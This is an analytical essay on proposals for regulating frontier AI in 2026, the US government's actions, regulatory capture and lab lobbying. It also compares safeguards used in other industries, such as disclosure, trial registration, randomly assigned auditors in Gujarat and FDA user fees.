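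The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious about blocking models. It lists ways to block them under "possible approaches" and suggests that policymakers could start with something lighter. In the version it describes most fully, the agency could act only if a required report or evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the result or got too little time or access, or if the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the danger. The framework also does not require the evaluator to finish before a model goes on sale, so the comparison with aircraft certification somewhat overstates its strictness.

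Anthropic had a reason for these limits, since a broad power to block models would have gone to the Trump administration. The company was in a legal fight with that administration, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

OpenAI's plan would require companies to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, for evaluation before release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She called this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission", because the test would constrain companies least when CAISI was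 busiest. She accepted that it was legitimate for OpenAI to want to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

The two labs also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a federal system is in place. Khan warned that Congress could write the override quickly, while the tests meant to replace the state laws would take years to develop. Anthropic says Congress should override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework, and then only for the functions the federal government takes over.

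In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by American stockbrokers, that polices them under government supervision. Labs would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

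Rivals praised this plan. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* quoted Altman calling it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk calling it "a good starting point". Their praise is weak evidence that the plan would make AI safer, because businesses often prefer a regulator that they fund and that starts with voluntary checks.

In July, Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. The reward for compliance would therefore include access to OpenAI's products. After AI executives pitched the idea at the G7 summit in June, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments and civil society should also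 help set the standards.

### What the government did

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An early draft would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft called for up to 90 days with each model. Technology companies pushed for 14 days, and the final order set the period at up to 30, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic praised the final order.

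The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access to those models and help it choose the "trusted partners" who receive them next. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

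Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a model anyway. Amazon had told officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and reach its hacking abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its models, but it also builds its own.

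The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department later allowed certain trusted partners to use them, and withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

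On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that this was "at the request of the US government". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. In Smillie (2026), *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, Altman acknowledged that the company had changed its plans or product during the talks.

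Adam Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that these steps together amount to licensing, although none does so alone. He made the same case in October in the legal publication Lawfare. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, but Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute shares the worry. He warned that officials could use the order's partner selection against companies they dislike.

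"De facto licensing" fairly describes June and July, when two companies needed the government's agreement to sell their models widely. A proper licensing system would also include published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release.

The administration finished its voluntary framework by 1 August but had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had previewed it with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A large lab that knows the rules can prepare its next model for them, whereas a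 start-up has to guess what they are. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

In late September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed a separate accord on their internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported the dates they set with the White House on 3 December. Each company is to form a safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for internal controls, and it aims to have independent board members review its compliance. These are promises, and the published terms give the auditor no power to stop a release.

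Congress may go further. Members have introduced early bills, including the FRONTIER Act, and Democrats take control of both houses in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

### Why a company might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. A rule that costs 100 million customers a dollar each may be worth $20 million to each of five companies. Few customers will write to a legislator over a dollar, but each company will pay a lobbyist. Stigler thought that control over who may enter the market was the most valuable thing an industry could get from government, apart from money.

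He tested this on American limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. States tended to set tighter limits where railway journeys were short and trucks competed best. This fits his theory, though officials also had ordinary reasons to worry about heavy trucks, such as poor roads, which his analysis included.

Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Stigler's account leaves out people who want a rule for moral reasons. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added them in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, so they backed laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because their legal competitors were closed. Politicians who voted for the laws received money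 from the bootleggers and could publicly justify their votes with the Baptists' moral argument.

Yandle's theory helps explain why a rule passes and what form it takes, but it does not show that the rule is bad. In 1977, environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal both supported changes to the US Clean Air Act that effectively made new power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Scrubbers reduced pollution, but some power stations could have cut it more cheaply by burning cleaner coal, and the rule gave them less reason to switch.

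The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in June 2023. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in AI risk, and the bootleggers are AI executives who would profit from a market protected from competition. The evidence on extinction warnings suggests that an executive can be both. In that case, knowing whether he is sincere does not tell us what effect the rule he supports would have.

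Capture can also produce weak rules, or none. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information.

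The study sampled a small number of opinions and did not measure whether capture had occurred. It is still useful because critics who look only for rules that burden start-ups would overlook a company that obtained a test no company can fail.

### How compliance costs fall on small developers

Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year for testing staff, audits and lawyers. (The figures are made up.) A small developer with revenue of $20 million would spend half of it on compliance. A lab with revenue of $20 billion would spend one two-thousandth, a share a thousand times smaller. Now suppose the rule applies only above $500 million in revenue:

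| Annual revenue | Share spent if everyone must comply | Share spent with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $400 million | 2.5% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The threshold removes the worst of the burden, since no covered company pays more than 2% of its revenue. It also creates a smaller problem, because a company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would take on $10 million in costs after gaining only $2 million in revenue. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing the duties in.

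Anthropic's proposed threshold resembles this one but adds a test for companies that earn little and spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with that research budget can afford $10 million, which is at most 1% of it. This is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic designed its rules to crush small competitors.

Hassabis would also exempt start-ups, but only until their models are good enough to compete with Google's. Because his threshold depends on capability, a small company that built a frontier model cheaply would face the full test at once. A 30-day wait would also hurt it more than Google, which can sell its existing models in the meantime, while the start-up may have nothing else to sell. OpenAI gives no threshold. Khan likened the company's proposed audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up tries to reach the frontier, and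 said that whether the plan protects established companies depends on where the threshold is and who pays.

The thresholds that burden newcomers least are not necessarily the safest. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. But a small company could build a dangerous model, and Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed to do so may fall. Hassabis's rule would cover that company, while Anthropic's would not until lawmakers changed the threshold.

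Anthropic's proposed agency could order a company to restrict a model already in use, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on the board of his proposed standards body and apply the same tests to open and closed models from every country. Once those tests became compulsory, Chinese open-weight models that had not passed them could not enter the US market. The rule might be justified on safety grounds and also be worth a great deal to Google.

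### Whether the rules would bind their authors

A company that wanted only to burden others would propose rules it already meets. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and risk reports and lets METR review some of its work, so complying with much of its own proposal would cost it less than a rival that does none of this. But Anthropic would also face new fines, scaled to its worldwide revenue, and possibly a ban on releasing further models.

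It might also fail its own requirement that readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning in a risk report from public information. Redactions as heavy as those in METR's October assessment would make that hard.

In June, the government blocked Anthropic's models two days after Amodei asked for a power to block models. Anthropic objected to how officials did it but did not withdraw the request. In a statement reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said the power should belong to a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This suggests the request was not purely advertising, because the shutdown gave Anthropic a good excuse to drop it.

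OpenAI's plan would bind OpenAI less, because the company could still release a model that CAISI considered dangerous. It would have to publish the findings and explain its response, which could embarrass it enough to change its decision. But for a risk such as a pandemic, embarrassment may not be a strong enough deterrent, and it would come too late to prevent the harm.

### What happens after harm

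Liability forces a company to bear some of the harm it causes, but none of the four plans covers it in much detail. Hassabis does not mention it. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", which shield companies from legal responsibility, although in 2025 it asked for some relief from liability. It does not say whether a victim would have to prove carelessness or whether following the federal rules would count as a defence. Khan observed that liability, the least developed part of the plan, is what would give the other duties their force.

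Anthropic proposes no new right to sue, but it would leave existing state law in place and says that obeying federal rules should not itself create immunity or a presumption against liability. A lab that accepted regulation to gain protection from lawsuits would have asked for the opposite.

Liability cannot do the whole job for the largest risks. Imagine a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, built by a company worth $1 trillion. The average harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has:

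Expected harm = 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

Most the company can expect to pay = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The lab's owners would therefore face at most a tenth of the expected harm, even if the courts worked perfectly. This supports having a power to block dangerous models in advance.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that requiring approval before release would put pressure on testers to hurry, because companies are eager to launch. She would rather have testers assess each company's most capable models every few months, whether or not the company plans to release them. That would also cover models that staff use internally and that a thief might steal.

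### What the labs lobbied for

OpenAI has often lobbied for weaker rules than it has called for in public. TIME reported in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, that the company had told European officials that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves under the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and argued that rules on frontier AI should come from the federal government. That argument is reasonable, but in 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for a voluntary partnership.

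By July 2026 OpenAI was praising state AI laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presented the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, a process he calls "reverse federalism". Meanwhile OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns against strict state rules on AI. Brockman gave his own money, so the donations are evidence about him more than about the company.

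Anthropic's record matches its statements better, although it hesitated at first. In 2024 it asked California to drop the parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state act before any harm occurred, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It later supported the transparency laws in all three states. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and in June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's new proposals. Such spending shows that a company wants a proposal adopted, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture as the motive.

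The 14-day review is harder to classify. Geo News reports that "tech companies" pushed for the shorter period but does not name them, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was among them. A company may also sincerely want a review but think 90 days is too long, since labs now release new models every few months.

### Sacks and the other opponents

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. In May 2026 he called Trump to warn that the planned executive order would slow innovation and help China. Geo News reports that the call surprised White House staff, who thought he supported the order.

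Amodei replied in 2025 that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that California's law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. The second point is stronger because anyone can check the threshold. The first is only partly convincing because it applies to start-ups that build apps on Claude but not to those that train competing models.

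Sacks is right that Anthropic has pushed hard for regulation and could benefit from it. But regulatory capture requires rules that serve the company at the public's expense, and the state laws he complained about mostly make large labs, including Anthropic, publish information and report accidents.

Opponents of regulation have at least as much money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict. Andreessen's firm also invests in AI companies and helped fund Leading the Future. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, compared with about $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic, although Meta's total covers all its businesses.

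Some critics want stronger rules written by people outside the industry. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry". Governments cannot follow this entirely, because the labs employ most of the people who know how to test these models. Khan suggests a more practical division, in which companies contribute expertise but a public body writes and publishes the final testing methods. She thinks control of the tests lasts longer than influence over the law itself, because the benchmark determines what counts as dangerous.

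### Antitrust and the agreement to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for the labs to slow down and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that they could discuss safety. American law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually leave customers paying more for less. An agreement to delay better models could break that law even if its purpose was to prevent a disaster. Altman said work on safety did not need to wait for a waiver.

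Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Courts generally require more than similar statements or behaviour to prove an agreement, and the labs kept releasing models that autumn. Still, the suit gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a pause with rivals.

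An antitrust waiver could be useful, but it could also be abused. Labs allowed to discuss which dangerous experiments to delay could also discuss when to launch products, and coordinating launches would be profitable for all of them. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, and officials could reduce the risk further by attending the meetings and publishing records of them. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

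US antitrust law gives competitors much more freedom to lobby together for a law than to agree among themselves to limit competition. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railways had not broken antitrust law by campaigning jointly for rules that would hurt trucking companies. AI labs therefore face less antitrust risk if they lobby together for a compulsory slowdown than if they agree on one themselves, so even a lab with no wish to exclude competitors has a reason to ask the government for one.

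## Safeguards used in other industries and how well they worked

A law can require companies to test their products without specifying who chooses the testers, who pays them or who sees the results. Medicine, pollution control and tobacco policy have dealt with these questions for decades. Their safeguards differ mainly in how much control they take from the company, ranging from disclosure, which takes none, to outright exclusion, which takes nearly all of it.

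### Disclosure

Disclosure rules make people who give advice or publish research reveal who paid them and what they stand to gain. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, found disclosure in virtually every policy on conflicts of interest, perhaps because the rules are cheap and nobody has to give up any income. But disclosure helps only if readers can work out how much the interest has affected the advice and correct for it.

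*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effects of disclosing conflicts of interest in an experiment with 147 students and jars of coins. Some students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. Others were advisers, who examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

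One group of advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more if the estimator guessed high, and some of their reports revealed this in large bold type just below the suggested value. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results:

| What advisers earned more for | Average advice | Advice compared with the adviser's own private estimate |
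|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Disclosure made the biased advice about $4 worse. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may have expected estimators to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate. Advisers may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. The estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough. They earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict, while the advisers earned more.

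People find it hard to disregard a number they have seen, even if they know someone chose it to mislead them. In another experiment Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from a person who wanted to push their answers up, or down. The warnings made no significant difference.

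Students playing for a few dollars with anonymous partners in a laboratory have little to lose by exaggerating, whereas a financial adviser could lose clients or a licence. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) acknowledges that laboratory experiments on disclosure have conflicting results, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms might reduce the harm. But it argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain has a stake in this argument because he made his name with experiments in which disclosure did harm. The argument is still reasonable, because real advisers are often biased without knowing it and their clients have no known right answer to check the advice against.

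Research ethicists have proposed that readers look beyond who paid for a study and consider five things: how much the funder stands to gain from a particular result, whether it would also gain from a reliable one, whether it has biased research before, how easy that kind of study is to manipulate, and whether anyone oversees the work. A drug company choosing which compound to take into an expensive trial benefits from an accurate result, so its funding may do no harm at that stage. But it has a reason to want a particular answer when it compares its approved drug with a rival's.

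Disclosure has helped people who study research more than people who read a single paper. Cochrane and Oostrom could not have measured sponsor bias without it. But even this use depends on people following disclosure rules, and Cain cites a 2001 survey that found scientific articles disclosed less than 1% of their authors' conflicts.

### Registration of studies in advance

Registering a clinical trial limits what researchers can change after seeing the results. They record the trial's design and primary outcome (the measure they will use to judge the treatment) in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Anyone can later compare the published paper with that record.

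This matters because a trial can measure many things. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If researchers track 20 unrelated measures and can choose the best one afterwards, the chance that at least one looks like a success is much higher:

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered before publication, and only two (8%) found such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on another heart-related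 measure, so many of them might have been reported as successes without registration.

Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations for the change. The later trials had not switched from placebos to stronger comparators. Drug companies had helped pay for or supplied medicines for 23 of the 25 later trials, and company involvement would normally make favourable results more common. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running trials. They say they cannot show that registration caused the change.

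The funding dates listed for the trials are another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when the registry opened to the public. Registration could have stopped those researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it cannot have influenced how they planned the trials. Very large trials also often find no significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, of which 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. That rate is closer to the rate in the later heart trials than in the earlier ones, although the review did not test the effect of registration.

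Oostrom's finding that the sponsor's advantage shrank once leading journals required registration points the same way.

A trial register works only if somebody compares it with the published papers. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and reported in 2019 that the papers for 58 of them had omitted planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosing the change. Registration also doesn't limit the choices a company makes beforehand. For example, a company can plan to test its drug against a weak rival given at too low a dose, register that plan and follow it exactly.

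### Auditors the company does not choose

The best test of any of these safeguards comes from Gujarat, in western India. In 1995 farmers there went to court because factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The high court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an independent environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, though an auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

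*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the plants, the auditors and the state's pollution regulator all agreed that this system produced unreliable reports. Plants that reported a payment had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

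The researchers and the regulator then randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 used a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
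- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to comply but not so low that it looks suspicious. The re-checks found only 19% in that range.

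Across all pollutants, the old system made the share of readings within the limit look 28.8 percentage points higher than it was. The new system removed 23.4 points of this:

28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 percentage points, a reduction of about 80%

Some auditors kept cheating under the new system. Auditors reported that 39% of plants were just below the particulate limit, while the re-checks found 14% in that range.

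Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two systems. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it was working under the new system. Gujarat's problem was therefore the way plants hired and paid auditors, and finding more honest auditors would not have solved it.

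Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network whose members ran the experiment, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. In Duflo and colleagues' results, however, most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The size of the average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if extreme readings count for less.

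Only the worst polluters reduced their pollution much, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This is because a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to be punished severely, even if its auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

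The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can collect the fixed fee and still take a bribe from the plant, and a reputation for leniency still brings in business if plants choose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings a benefit of $7,300, and they warn that the people doing the re-checks might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

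### What India did with the result

Gujarat's regulator approved the new system in 2012 and introduced it in 2015, after the high court agreed. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reported that the on-site re-checks had not yet begun. The regulator's officials examined the paperwork themselves. 3ie's admission that a central part was missing is credible because 3ie helped to pay for the experiment and has an interest in making it look influential. The 80% reduction in false reports therefore came from a stricter system than the one Gujarat introduced. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar systems but did not adopt them.

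In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules call for random assignment and bar auditors from having financial ties to the plants they inspect. However, they leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines, and one clause lets auditors audit projects "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company). It is unclear how this clause fits with random assignment. Auditors must also keep what they learn about a project strictly confidential, so the public may never see the results.

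Even a truthful audit needs someone to act on it. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chair of Bihar's state board, told the outlet that the authorities would still have to act on the violations auditors found.

Few other industries have tried anything like the Gujarat system. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which anyone other than the audited company hired the auditor.

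### Pooled research funding

A pooled fund can separate a company from the research it pays for, much as the central fund separated Gujarat's plants from their auditors. This is one kind of funding firewall, an arrangement in which a company pays for work that it cannot choose, direct or suppress. The cases of two organisations that claimed to have a firewall show how much its effectiveness depends on the details.

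The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study the harm from air pollution, and each side has provided about half of its core budget. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World began in 2017, when the cigarette company Philip Morris International promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. The company also sells IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. Such alternatives to cigarettes brought in nearly 40% of its revenue in 2024.

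| | Health Effects Institute | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the board | The EPA and the vehicle makers agreed on the first directors, who worked for neither | The foundation chose its directors, and the company had no seat |
| Who set the questions | A committee of outside scientists, after consulting the sponsors | The foundation, within a founding purpose that favoured alternatives to cigarettes |
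| Who could withdraw the money | Either side, though the other's half would remain | Philip Morris International, under certain conditions, which would have left almost nothing |

The institute's sponsors are vehicle makers, who would complain if it exaggerated the harm from exhaust, and the EPA, which would complain if it played the harm down. The institute also has one committee choose studies and another criticise the results, and it publishes both the studies and the criticism.

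Its best-known project was a reanalysis of two studies from the 1990s that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups doubted the findings and demanded the data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. The researchers gave the data to the institute instead, and its independent team largely confirmed the original results in 2000. In 2015 an institute panel also reviewed the research on miners that consultants for engine makers had disputed, and judged it sound enough to use to estimate the risk of lung cancer from diesel exhaust.

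Other results pleased the vehicle makers. In 2015 the institute reported that exhaust from new, cleaner diesel engines had not caused lung cancer in rats that breathed it for most of their lives. A body that always ruled against its industry sponsors would be no more trustworthy than one that always ruled for them. But these are a few prominent cases, and nobody has systematically compared the institute's studies with similar studies funded by others.

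The foundation's agreement with Philip Morris International also promised independence. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped create the global tobacco treaty while at the World Health Organization (WHO). But the WHO told governments not to work with the foundation, and the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said they would refuse its money. In 2019 Yvette van der Eijk, Lisa Bero and Ruth Malone examined the foundation's legal documents and concluded that it was not independent in practice. The foundation spent more on communications than on research grants in 2018, according to its tax return.

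None of this shows that any particular study the foundation funded was wrong. Cochrane's reviewers have found strong evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do, so part of the case for alternatives is sound. That evidence does not cover heated tobacco products such as IQOS. The firewall kept the company away from individual grants, but it was weak because it took effect only after the foundation's purpose had been set, and that purpose determined which questions mattered.

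In 2020 the company and the foundation roughly halved the later payments. They ended the agreement in 2023 with a last grant of $122.5 million, and the foundation said it would take no more money from the tobacco industry. It became Global Action to End Smoking in 2024. The company can no longer withdraw its support over an unwelcome result, but the renamed organization started out with the company's money.

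The Health Effects Institute's funding is balanced only while both of its opposed sponsors, the EPA and industry, keep paying. A government can lose interest in research as easily as a company can, and in July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its research office.

### Separating the company from the decision

In the United States, a drug company runs and pays for the trials of its own drug, first on a small number of people and then on larger groups, but it cannot sell the drug until the regulator, the FDA, approves it. The FDA tells the company what evidence it expects, can halt a trial that looks unsafe, and receives detailed data on individual patients, which its own statisticians can reanalyse.

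Until 1962, American drug companies had to show only that a drug was safe. Congress then required proof that it worked, and the FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984, the agency had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. The FDA also sees unfavourable trials that are never published in journals, as it did with antidepressants.

Companies also pay for much of the FDA's work. In the 1980s drug reviews often took more than two years, and patients with AIDS protested the delays. Congress introduced user fees in 1992, and in return the FDA agreed to meet review deadlines. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a typical new drug, and fees provide about two thirds of the FDA's budget for human drugs.

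A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient agency. The fee resembles the fixed payment in Gujarat in both respects. Critics worry more about the negotiations held every five years, when the FDA discusses the programme's goals and deadlines with the industry before Congress renews the fees. Because the FDA needs this money, it has a reason to keep the companies satisfied, which could lead to regulatory capture. The present arrangement expires in September 2027.

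The evidence on user fees is mixed. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA staff used the agency's own data to dispute the finding. In the same year, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that the harm from unsafe drugs was smaller even under pessimistic assumptions. Deadlines might well save lives overall while causing some bad decisions. Public money could also pay for fast reviews, so the benefits of speed do not show that companies should fund them.

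The separation between a regulator and the companies it oversees can weaken even without improper payments. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of the agency's 11 outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. A congressional investigation found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, and had written a briefing document for the advisers with the company. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

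Drug approval also leaves some sponsor bias in place. The law generally requires a drug to work, but not to work better than existing treatments, so the company can still choose a weak comparator.

### Keeping the company out

Tobacco control has the strictest safeguards. Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty, which came into force in 2005, requires governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the companies only when strictly necessary and to make those meetings public. They also advise governments to refuse partnerships with the industry, voluntary codes it drafts and its offers of help with legislation.

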